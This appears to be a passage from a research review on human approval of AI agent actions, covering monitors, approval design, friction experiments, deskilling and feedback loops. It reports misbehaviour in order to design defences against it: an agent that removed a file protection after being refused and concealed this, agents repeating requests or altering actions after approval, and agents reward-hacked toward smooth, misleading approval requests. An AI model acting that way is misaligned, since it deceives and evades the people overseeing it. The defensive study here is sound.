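The symbol ∪ combines the lists, and ⊇ means that the new file's list contains at least everything in the combined list. In the invoice example, `report.csv` inherits the entry "raw invoice rows". A file of totals calculated from those rows would inherit that entry too, but the user does want to send the totals, so the monitor must also check how the agent produced the file. It then reports that the action is allowed, that it violates the user's restriction, or that the record is too incomplete to tell.

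In 120 test cases with a violation, the monitor detected 107 (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alerts in 120 harmless cases. Its detection rate was 95% for local violations and 86% for cumulative ones. When Hossain and colleagues stopped it from comparing actions with the user's restriction, it found only 37.5% of the cumulative violations. General warnings about sensitive actions are therefore a poor substitute for the restriction in the user's own words. The rate was 64% when parts of the event record were missing.

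These misses matter because the volunteers always saw a correct statement. With one, they caught 58 of 80 cumulative violations (72.5%). If the statement were missing whenever the monitor failed, and people caught nothing in those cases, they would catch

0.8625 × 0.725 ≈ 0.63,

or about 63%. That is no better than the log, with which people caught 51 of 80 (64%). The assumption is pessimistic, since some people would look through the history anyway. A confident statement that leaves something out might make them less likely to look, however, which is how a tool against automation bias could end up causing it.

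The monitor can also block actions by itself. In 120 runs with each of two small language models as agents, blocking reduced the number of runs with a harmful outcome from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. Hossain and colleagues conclude that the program should block clear violations and leave the "unknown" cases to a person. The request would then have to name the missing evidence, for instance "there is no record of where this file came from".

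### Words the supervisor understands

*The Decision Packet* describes a request that failed even though its buttons, filters and recommendations worked. One of the author's agents produced a page of 15 decisions about a research project on a writing tool. The text was full of test codes and private jargon from the agent's session, and the author made none of the decisions. The rewritten page used plain language (one row began "Idea: piling up metaphors instead of explaining"), and the author made all 15 decisions in one sitting.

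This is one practitioner's report about their own tool, and seeing the first version may have made the second easier. The failure was obvious because the author left everything unanswered, but someone who gets an equally obscure yes/no prompt in the middle of a task may just click "yes".

The author's software can now reject a page with missing fields, but it can't check whether the text is clear. The author suggests asking someone who hasn't seen the conversation to read a row and explain what each option would do, then rewriting the row if they can't.

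A button should also apply only to the items the supervisor can see. In the same software, a supervisor can filter the page to show only routine rows, but "Take all remaining" still accepts the recommendations in the hidden rows. In an invented example, that would include an upgrade to a payments service during a freeze. The software does record which answers came from bulk acceptance, so a later reader won't mistake 30 rows accepted at once for 30 separate decisions.

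### Tying the answer to the action

A good request is of little use if the program then runs something the supervisor didn't approve. European rules for electronic payments deal with a similar problem by linking each approval code to the amount and payee that the payer sees. If either changes, the code becomes invalid.

Kodathala and colleagues apply the same idea to agents. A gateway, a program on a separate machine, stores the agent's tool call and computes a digest, a short code that changes if any detail of the call changes. The gateway builds the approval card from the stored call, and the user's phone signs the digest. After approval, the gateway runs the stored call. If the agent sends different details at that point, the gateway reports a mismatch and runs nothing. Each approval works once and expires after a set time.

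In the researchers' simulations, attempts to change an action after approval always succeeded when the approval covered a whole session and never succeeded when it covered the exact call. Of the eight approval mechanisms they could measure in widely used agent frameworks, three kept the approved details fixed, one did so partially, and four allowed a different action to run. These results describe the default mechanisms, and a careful developer can close some of the gaps.

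Even an exact request may refer to something that changes after approval. Suppose the shop manager approves deleting the 38,900 customers without a recent payment, and one of them pays before the command runs. A command that selects customers by date could still delete that account. The approval should therefore apply only to the listed accounts, and the program should check the list again just before it deletes anything. Approval of a script, such as those behind the uninformative prompts in the reports of damaged files, should cover its contents as well as its name.

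An unanswered request should never count as approval. AWS normally blocks the action when time runs out, while Joshi objects that denying a request automatically means answering on the person's behalf. The two positions are compatible if the action stays blocked and the record reads "no answer" instead of "refused". If it reads "refused", the agent might abandon a good plan that the user never rejected. Joshi also recommends giving each request its own ID, so that a click can't apply to the wrong one. If the user stops the agent, all open requests should lapse, and a late click on "approve" should do nothing.

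### What a refusal covers

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tried to edit a protected file and was refused. The agent removed the protection, made the edit and never mentioned it. The paper's example of correct behaviour is an agent that told the user about the block and left the protection alone.

Explaining a refusal helps somewhat. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a system that checks agents' tool calls against rules. When agents received the reason for a denial, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Agents met the missing requirement and completed the action after only 9.1% of denials, though this was up from 5.5%. Joshi recommends stating in every refusal who or what refused and that the action didn't happen, and forbidding workarounds when the rule is strict. Joshi calls the question of whether models obey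 such instructions "Open".

A stronger design makes the program enforce the refusal. The supervisor refuses both the particular email and its effect, such as sending raw invoice rows outside the company. The program can then check whether later actions, such as uploading the rows to a shared folder or pasting them into a message, would have the same effect. This check depends on lineage tracking, so it will miss whatever that tracking misses. When the program can't tell whether a new action has the same effect, it should ask the supervisor again and mention the earlier refusal.

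The program also has to limit repeated requests. The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built allows one open request per session, merges duplicates and locks the agent out after three refusals. In simulations with an imperfect reviewer, repeated requests always got a harmful action through without these limits, and 45% to 60% of attempts still succeeded with them. The reviewer's error rates were assumptions, but the limits can't make up for a supervisor who misses harmful requests.

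### A template for one shell command

In this invented example, the shop's manager asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent proposes a command that deletes a folder of temporary files. A bare approval request would show only the command, which would look harmless because it contains the word "tmp".

| Field | Who fills it in | What the supervisor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Your instruction | Program, copied from your message | "Free up space on the web server, but don't delete anything customers sent us." |
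| Why you are seeing this | Program | Permanent deletion on a live server always needs approval. |
| Exact action | Program, from the tool call | `rm -r /srv/shop/tmp/2025` on the live server. This permanently deletes the folder and everything in it. |
| Consequence | Program, from the file list, order database and backup settings | Deletes 18,240 files (61 GB). Customers uploaded 312 of them as photos for orders that haven't shipped. The nightly backup skips this folder. |
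| Not known | Program | 1,105 files have no record of where they came from. |
| Evidence | Program | The full file list; the 312 photos with their order numbers; the backup settings. |
| Options | Program, using the agent's suggestions | Delete only the 16,823 files that have a known origin and didn't come from customers. Move the whole folder to the archive disk for 30 days. Delete the whole folder. Delete nothing. |
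| What your answer covers | Program | The option you choose, once, for the files on this list, until 14:30. If the files change, you will get a new request. |
| If you don't answer | Program | The files stay where they are, and the log records "no answer". |
| If you refuse | You | Choose whether to refuse only this command or any action that removes these files. You can add a reason. |
| Agent's explanation (unchecked, closed by default) | Agent | "These are old temporary files and are safe to remove." |

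Each option needs an exact command that the supervisor can open before choosing. The program also has to work out each option's consequences. The line about customer photos is the hardest to produce, because somebody has to connect the file list to the order database in advance. Without that connection, all 18,240 files would belong under "Not known", and moving the folder to the archive disk would be the sensible choice.

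The template doesn't recommend an option. *The Decision Packet* marks a recommended option without preselecting it, while the Ledger leaves the judgement entirely to the supervisor. Neither source compares the two approaches. For an irreversible deletion, leaving out the recommendation at least avoids anchoring the supervisor on the agent's choice.

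## Does making the supervisor slow down help?

The template for the temporary files has no countdown or "Are you sure?" box, though many designers would add one to slow down people who approve too quickly. Deliberate friction takes several forms, which affect different parts of a decision. The table applies six of these forms to the online shop's command to delete old customers.

| Kind of friction | In the shop | Intended effect |
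|---|---|---|
| Forced wait | The "Yes" button stays grey for ten seconds | Prevent a reflex click and leave time for second thoughts |
| Second confirmation | "Are you sure?" appears after the click | Catch slips, such as hitting the wrong button |
| Typing a name | The manager has to type `customers` | Make the manager read what the command will affect |
| Own judgement first | Before showing the command, the program asks how many customers the manager expects to delete | Give the manager an answer to compare with the agent's |
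| Question about an assumption | "What has to be true for this to be safe?" | Direct attention to the weakest part of the plan |
| Highlighting | The program marks `last_order` with the note "subscription renewals don't update this column" | Direct attention to the part most likely to be wrong |

Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish friction that helps people resist an impulse, such as a waiting period before a purchase, from friction that interrupts autopilot. A supervisor clicking through routine prompts is acting more on autopilot than on impulse, and may sit through a ten-second wait without paying more attention.

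A second confirmation gives the supervisor no new information. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and two independent checks at that rate would stop about 25% (1 − 0.864²). But the same person answering the same question a second later is hardly an independent check, so the real gain would probably be much smaller.

Making people type the name of what they are about to delete helps if the name is wrong. A developer who meant to delete a test database may well stop when the program asks them to type `production`. In the shop, though, the manager would correctly type `customers` and still delete the records of 2,300 people with paid subscriptions.

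### Highlighting doubtful passages

The case for speed bumps rests largely on a field experiment by MIT and Accenture. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports that 140 of Accenture's research professionals took part. Chakraborty is Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, and the highlighting tool used in the experiment came from one of the company's innovation centres.

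MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes the experiment in more detail. Participants had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles, and could use as much of a text by ChatGPT as they liked. A control group saw the text without highlighting. Another group saw doubtful statements in orange and, below the text, a blue list of things from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out. The group with the heaviest highlighting also saw purple marks on terms that were probably correct because they matched the prompt and trusted sources.

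| Highlighting | Omissions found | Time compared with no highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | |
| Errors and omissions | 54% | No statistically significant difference |
| Errors, omissions and probably correct text | 48% | 43% longer for the first summary, 61% longer for the second |

The heaviest highlighting slowed people down a lot, and they found no more omissions with it than with the lighter version. Purple highlighting marked text that needed no correction, so readers may have spent time on passages they could have skipped. An approval request that puts a coloured label on every harmless detail could have the same effect.

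People without highlighting also missed 31% more errors in the first summary than people with it, and 10% more in the second. These figures are relative, so you can't work out the catch rate from them. Missing 31% more errors could mean missing about 13 instead of 10, or about 65 instead of 50.

The highlighting was also better than a real tool might produce, because people had helped make it. Even so, participants who were given a list of omissions found only about half of them. The researchers also planted some errors without highlighting them, but the article doesn't report separately how many of those errors participants caught. That number matters because readers may assume unmarked text has passed a check.

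Participants in all three groups answered almost identically when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, the MIT researcher Renée Richardson Gosline interprets this as possible overconfidence. The answers could also be accurate if participants had corrected the marked errors without learning to find others.

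The lighter highlighting worked mainly by giving people information, and it didn't measurably slow them down. This makes it similar to a decision package. In an approval request, an orange mark would become a line under "Consequence" or "Not known", so a designer doesn't have to choose between highlighting and a decision package.

The source of the highlighting also matters, because highlighting that conveys the AI's own suggestion gives people no independent reason to doubt that suggestion. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), wrong AI suggestions misled both professional tutors and online participants who were making tutoring decisions, whether the suggestions came as a label, written reasoning or highlighted passages.

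### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

Medicine has long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to make doctors think again before they settle on a diagnosis. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them on people working with AI advice.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the meals it had overlooked the right ingredient. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, had to answer first and could then revise, or had to wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

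When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its advice chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. With the forcing designs, those figures were 48% and 27%. People with no AI chose the right ingredient 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

The forcing designs barely changed overall accuracy. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without. They did better with the designs when the AI was wrong, but the averages imply that they did slightly worse when it was right, falling from about 72% to 67%. An approval step with the same effect would lead supervisors to refuse more harmful actions, but also more harmless ones.

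The three designs didn't differ significantly, so a 30-second wait seemed to work about as well as writing down an answer first. However, the AI's answer stayed hidden during the wait, and people could work on their own. A countdown on an approval request usually runs while the agent's proposal is on the screen. To copy the experiment, the shop's program would have to ask the manager, before showing the command, how many customers they expected to delete. A manager who had guessed 5,000 would then have a reason to question the figure of 41,200.

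Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys mental effort. People who scored high benefited more when the task was to choose both the right ingredient and its best replacement. For finding the right ingredient alone, both groups gained about equally. High scorers went from 8% to 29%, and the rest went from 9% to 26%.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They slightly preferred the simpler designs, but that difference could be due to chance. However, participants who did better when the advice was wrong tended to like and trust the system less. This matters for approval steps because users can often switch them off, as many Claude Code users already have.

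Later research doesn't always find a benefit. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. They failed especially among people low in need for cognition, who may most need the help.

### Adding only time

Some newer experiments come closer to testing a plain delay. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. On each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, then rated their trust in the AI after learning the correct answer. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

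Forced pauses at moments of high trust made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but slowing them down at moments of low trust didn't make them more willing to accept good advice. This is some of the best evidence for a pause, but the participants had already worked out their own answer, which gave them something to think about while they waited that supervisors of agents often lack.

The researchers also gave people reasons why the AI might be wrong when their trust was high, and reasons why it might be right when their trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. It would be useful to show supervisors reasons to doubt the AI only when they trust it too much, but a program would have to detect when that happens. Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't predict trust accurately from people's behaviour alone, and asking supervisors to rate their trust would add another prompt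 to every request.

People can also spend longer on a decision and still defer to the AI. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants facing higher stakes deliberated longer but tended to accept more wrong advice. The difference in the main measure of reliance could be due to chance, so the result doesn't show that deliberation is harmful. It does make time spent a poor measure of how well someone has checked.

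*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested six kinds of friction with 24 people doing short writing tasks with a chatbot. In one, people had to hold down four keys in the corners of the keyboard to read the answer. In another, they had to draft their own reply before the chatbot responded. All six increased workload and the time people took, but only some helped people remember the material.

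Chen and Gero conclude that effort helps when people put it into the task and gets in the way when it goes into satisfying the interface. Waiting out a countdown or holding down four keys can get in the way like this, because people learn nothing about a database from doing either.

### Giving a reason

Asking for a written reason at least makes people say something about their decision. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested this with 129 university students. The students wrote proposals for analysing data and received eight AI suggestions, four of them deliberately flawed. One of the four cited an invented theory, and another recommended irrelevant data. About half the students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while the others also had to write down why.

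| | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 65% | 81% | 0.5 |
| Choice and written reason | 41% | 86% | 1.3 |

The d′ values, calculated from the acceptance rates, show that students who had to give a reason got better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, not just more suspicious. This is a better result than Buçinca and colleagues got, although the tasks were very different.

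But many of the written reasons were superficial, and some students didn't know enough to see what was wrong. The benefit could also be smaller when almost every request is harmless, because "routine command" is then a true and easy reason to give.

Designers can also ask a more specific question. For high-stakes moments, Mitchell and colleagues suggest "what assumption does this approval rest on?" In the shop, a good answer would be "that a customer who hasn't ordered anything is no longer paying us". The manager could check that, but someone who didn't know how renewals worked might never think of that assumption.

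In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-generated plans and drafts for writing tasks. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan, another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed or failed, and a third did both. A control group just clicked "Proceed". Three of the five plans contained a planted error.

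According to the abstract, the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. In the simple comparison, people who answered it accepted fewer flawed plans than people who answered the what-if question, but did not differ significantly from the control group. Answering both questions brought no clear benefit either.

In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the question about assumptions instead made people less accurate than the control group. But this analysis exactly reverses the order of the four groups, and it also suggests that plans with errors were easier to judge, although people had done worse on them. The researchers may have coded right and wrong answers the wrong way round. If so, the adjusted result would favour the question about assumptions. We can't tell from the study as published whether the question works.

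### Supervising agents

Most of these experiments concern advice or text, which a person can change before anything happens. There is less evidence from agents, and it is less encouraging. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people as they oversaw agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but they never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and some misread the evidence they had.

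Participants were about equally confident on every task, even though they found far more defects on some tasks than on others. Visible failures sometimes made them look more closely, but the effect didn't always last. A forced wait would have given these participants more time to do the wrong checks. A request that named the missing test might have helped them more.

Judging in advance doesn't necessarily help with agents either. In the experiment where people approved 40% of overreaching actions, Yan also had some participants write permission rules before the agent started. This resembles recording one's own judgement first, except that people judged types of action instead of a particular case. In the first 94 usable submissions, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking about every action did. Only 16 of those people had written rules, but the full sample gave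 a similar result.

Participants with rules also approved 67% of the overreaching actions that still reached them as prompts. Yan cautions that this result can't show that writing rules made people careless, because the rules determined which actions they saw. Still, a supervisor who has thought about deletions in general has to consider each specific deletion when it comes up.

### Getting used to friction

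The main objection to friction is that people will get used to it, as they do to prompts. Most of the experiments are too short to test this. The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues took participants about 15 minutes, the one by Ghosh and colleagues took about an hour, and the one by Tao and colleagues was a single class activity. In the Accenture experiment, the advantage of highlighting shrank from the first summary to the second. This could be an early sign of habituation, but the second summary may have been different, or the control group may have improved with practice.

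In the three-week experiment with the secret app store, changing the warning's appearance slowed the decline in rejections but didn't stop it, and a supervisor's job lasts much longer than three weeks. A countdown is the same every time, so people can easily learn to switch to another window until it ends. They can also get used to clicking through "Are you sure?" automatically, or typing the same few words whenever they are asked for reasons. Chen and Gero had to block repeated text because people could otherwise pad a short prompt to reach the minimum length.

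The best defence against habituation may be to put something new and relevant in each request. Facts about the particular action differ from one request to the next without any effort from the designer. One request might include a warning about 312 customer photos, and the next a warning about a backup that failed last night. People may still get used to the layout, but they can't answer a question about the number of photos from memory.

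### When the effort is worth it

Friction is useful when it gives supervisors a fact they lacked or makes them work out something that could change their answer. Highlighting can point out a fact, and asking for an estimate or a written reason can make them work something out. A wait may help if the supervisor has evidence to examine and would otherwise click too soon, but without such evidence it only adds time. People also took longer with the Cumulative Consent Ledger than with a bare prompt, but they had more to read.

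Even when slowing supervisors down helps, it takes too much time to use on routine actions. Suppose that writing a reason takes a minute and raises the catch rate by 24 percentage points, as it did for the students. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, supervisors would spend about 70 hours writing to catch each additional harmful action. If earlier filtering raised the share of harmful requests to one in 20, that time would fall to under an hour and a half. The minute is a guess and the students' gain may not carry over, but the difference is large enough to justify reserving written reasons for the most dangerous actions.

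For the shop's deletion, the program could ask the manager how many customers they expect to delete and then show the decision package. If the manager still wants to delete all 41,200, the program could ask why the 2,300 with recent payments should be deleted. The manager would have to look at the list to answer that sensibly, but could type `customers` without looking at it.

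## Do supervisors lose skill while the AI does the work?

The shop manager can question a deletion only if they know how the shop records renewals. People usually learn such things by doing the work, and they lose that practice when an agent takes over.

Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of automation* in 1983. Automation takes over the ordinary cases and leaves people the abnormal ones, but people need regular practice on ordinary cases to stay able to handle abnormal ones. As the machine becomes more capable, its operator therefore becomes less prepared for its failures. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is happening to people who supervise AI agents.

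### Three problems that look alike

A supervisor who misses an error may not have lost any skill. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, separate an expert who hasn't followed the current situation, a reviewer who defers to the machine, and a reviewer whose competence has declined. In the shop, all three could end with the manager approving the same bad deletion:

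| Problem | What happens in the shop | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Poor situation awareness | The manager understands renewals but doesn't know that the agent moved some subscribers to another table this morning | Time and information to catch up |
| Automation bias | The manager could find the mistake but assumes the agent has already checked | Judging the case before seeing the agent's answer |
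| Missing skill | The manager has forgotten, or never knew, that renewals don't update `last_order` | Practice or training |

Situation awareness means noticing and understanding what is happening. Gaube and colleagues consider it necessary for taking over safely when an AI system fails.

A tester could distinguish a lack of skill from other problems by briefing the manager fully, hiding the agent's recommendation and then presenting a planted error. A manager who has plenty of time, pays attention and still misses the error probably lacks the skill to catch it. Few studies do all this, so a drop in performance often has several possible explanations.

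Someone may also lack a skill because they never learned it. To show that a person has lost a skill, researchers need an earlier measurement of that person. Showing that AI kept a skill from forming requires comparing learners who used AI with similar learners who didn't.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in only one study. That study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

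Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopies in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction so that the doctors could get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

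Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients examined without it (22.4%). The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The detection rate can't show what share of the patients with adenomas the doctors caught, because nobody knows how many patients had them. If adenomas were less common among the later patients, the rate would have fallen even if the doctors were as good as ever. The later patients may well have been different, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies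 in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the doctors may instead have been rushed or tired, because they had nearly twice as many patients. He also doubts that people with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

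The Stanford gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) that the study has no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back, so nobody can check whether the doctors were hurrying. She also thinks differences between the patients probably remained after the statistical adjustment.

In the same three months, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients whose colonoscopies were done with AI, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, and the software helped at all, their detection rate with it should have been closer to 28.4% or above it. A change in patients or workload would explain lower rates both with and without AI. But the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be chance, and the software may have made up for only part of a real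 decline in skill.

The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on AI days and 22.4% on AI-free days, which looks like a benefit of the software. Budzyń and colleagues argue that if exposure to AI had made the doctors worse on their AI-free days, this comparison would overstate the benefit. They say the same could be true of earlier trials that compared colonoscopy with and without AI.

The drop was also uneven. Among the 19 doctors, the five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The men's drop could be due to chance. The women did about a quarter of the colonoscopies but accounted for about two-thirds of the overall drop. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good result tends to be followed by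 a more ordinary one.

Even if the software did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI makes doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That would be a problem of attention, which could appear within weeks and might go away as quickly.

In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation" instead. When software reliably watches for polyps, doctors may practise spotting them less and put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient was almost unchanged (0.062 before and 0.063 after), which fits this reading,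 but advanced adenomas were too rare for the result to be conclusive. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Two studies that found no decline

One such trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were less experienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

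| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after taking the AI away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may disappear once the AI is gone.

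The two results may be compatible. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian interval includes a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall. The Norwegian study also ignored polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it could not have detected the same decline if the Polish doctors were mainly missing tiny adenomas. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and an average of 17 months passed between their first-stage and last-stage colonoscopies, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill.

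*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting closer to the Polish arrangement, because colonoscopies with and without AI went on side by side. One centre installed the software in half its examination rooms, and the researchers compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI to 2,356 similar ones without it over three years. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving in the rooms without AI, and the others showed no significant change.

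This is some evidence against Pedersen and colleagues' suggestion that continued use of AI explains the Polish drop, since doctors were still using the software here too. But the study didn't randomise patients, and as Pedersen and colleagues note, doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. The study also had no group that never used AI, so we can't tell whether the doctors would have improved more without it.

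Together, the three studies suggest that a rapid, general loss of skill is unlikely, but a smaller decline remains possible. They may also understate the risk for people who supervise agents, because doctors using the software keep most of their practice. These doctors still steer the camera, look at the bowel wall and decide what to remove, whereas a manager whose agent writes every database command may not write one for a year.

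### Pilots and recent practice

Airline pilots are a closer match in this respect, because the autopilot flies much of the route for them. Gan and Gan report that Casner and colleagues (2014) tested pilots in a simulator and found that those who rely on automation keep their hand-flying skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires.

A 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues, cited by Gan and Gan, found that unused skills fade faster when they depend on thinking and accuracy than when they are physical. Judging an approval request depends almost entirely on thinking and accuracy, so without practice, supervisors probably lose this skill faster than they would a physical one.

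According to Gan and Gan, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. How much the pilots had flown recently predicted their performance better than their total flight experience or the time since they left flight school. This suggests that ten years of writing database commands doesn't ensure that a supervisor can still review them well if they wrote their last one two years ago.

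Haslbeck and Hoermann's finding is weaker than Budzyń and his co-authors suggest in their reply, where they cite it as evidence that automation has diminished pilots' manual skills. The study compares pilots with each other, and those who had flown more recently may have differed in other ways, such as the routes or aircraft they were assigned. Gan and Gan conclude that neither the aviation nor the colonoscopy evidence isolates the effect of a change in practice on later unaided detection. Still, the pilot studies are the best reason to think that experienced people can lose a skill they don't use.

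### When the skill never forms

A junior employee who has used agents from the first day has no old skill to lose. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this situation in an experiment with people learning a programming library, a collection of ready-made code with its own rules. According to Gan and Gan, AI assistance affected what participants learned, and the outcome depended on how they interacted with it. Because the experiment was about forming a skill, we can't use it to estimate how quickly an experienced programmer would forget one.

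Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, similarly distinguishes programmers who let AI replace their practice from those who use it to practise better. A programmer of each kind can hand in the same AI-assisted program, but they will differ in what they have learned. From 2018 to 2025, Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website that doesn't enforce any limit on AI. He then checked which of them appeared on the rosters of two major competitions that forbid AI and supervise entrants in person.

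Yao interprets the patterns as a sign that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who let it replace practice. But the programmers chose how to use AI, so those who let it do the work may have been less committed to begin with. The study is more useful as a warning that an employer who looks only at records of work done with AI can't tell which employees could find an error without it.

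AI can also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained in colonoscopy with AI and doctors who had trained conventionally. Those trained with AI did better in their later independent work, though the study included only six doctors. The less experienced Norwegian doctors also showed no sign that AI had held them back. In both cases the learners still did the whole examination themselves while the software flagged possible abnormalities. A trainee who only approves an agent's finished commands gets much less practice.

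Skill that never forms may be a more serious problem for an organisation than skill that fades, because it is harder to see. The manager who used to write database commands may remember that something about renewals was tricky and look it up, but a successor who never wrote them may not know there is anything to look up. When the manager retires, the organisation has less skill to draw on without the AI, even if nobody has forgotten anything.

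### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who use agents have fewer chances to look for evidence, consider alternatives and build knowledge, all of which oversight requires. Beginners may never become experts at the tasks they hand over. Experts also rely on AI too much, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

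Their position paper relies on other people's research and contains no new experiment. Much of that research concerns attention. Developers describe checking an agent's output as "stultifying" and feel distant from code they have to review. These accounts fit the falling refusal rate in Anthropic's test, but they aren't evidence of lost skill.

By Bainbridge's argument, people lose skill because they stop doing the work, and they would stop even if nobody asked them to approve anything. A manager who lets the agent run without approval requests gets even less practice than one who reads them carefully. Delegation therefore explains lost skill better than oversight does, so the slogan is also slightly off about the cause. Overseeing a long stream of dull requests explains lost attention. Sending fewer requests would help with that, but it wouldn't give the manager any practice in writing or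 checking commands.

### Careless approvals as training signals

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a way in which tired supervisors could make the agents worse. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users disapprove of what they do. The proposed loop runs as follows:

1. A tired or unskilled supervisor approves a request because it reads smoothly.
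2. The developer's system counts the approval as a success.
3. Training makes the agent more likely to produce similar requests, with confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
4. Such requests give the next supervisor less reason to stop and think, so careless approvals become more common.

This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever the developer measures approval but wants correct, well-examined actions. Mitchell and colleagues call it a form of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Here, the score can be wrong because the human who gives it may approve a bad action.

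How careless do supervisors have to be before the loop starts? Suppose an agent can word its request candidly, mentioning the 2,300 recent payments, or smoothly, leaving them out. Invented approval rates for each kind of supervisor might be:

| Supervisor | Candid request approved | Smooth request approved |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 30% |
| Careless | 80% | 99% |

If q is the share of decisions made by careful supervisors, training on approvals favours the smooth wording when

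0.30q + 0.99(1 − q) > 0.90q + 0.80(1 − q),

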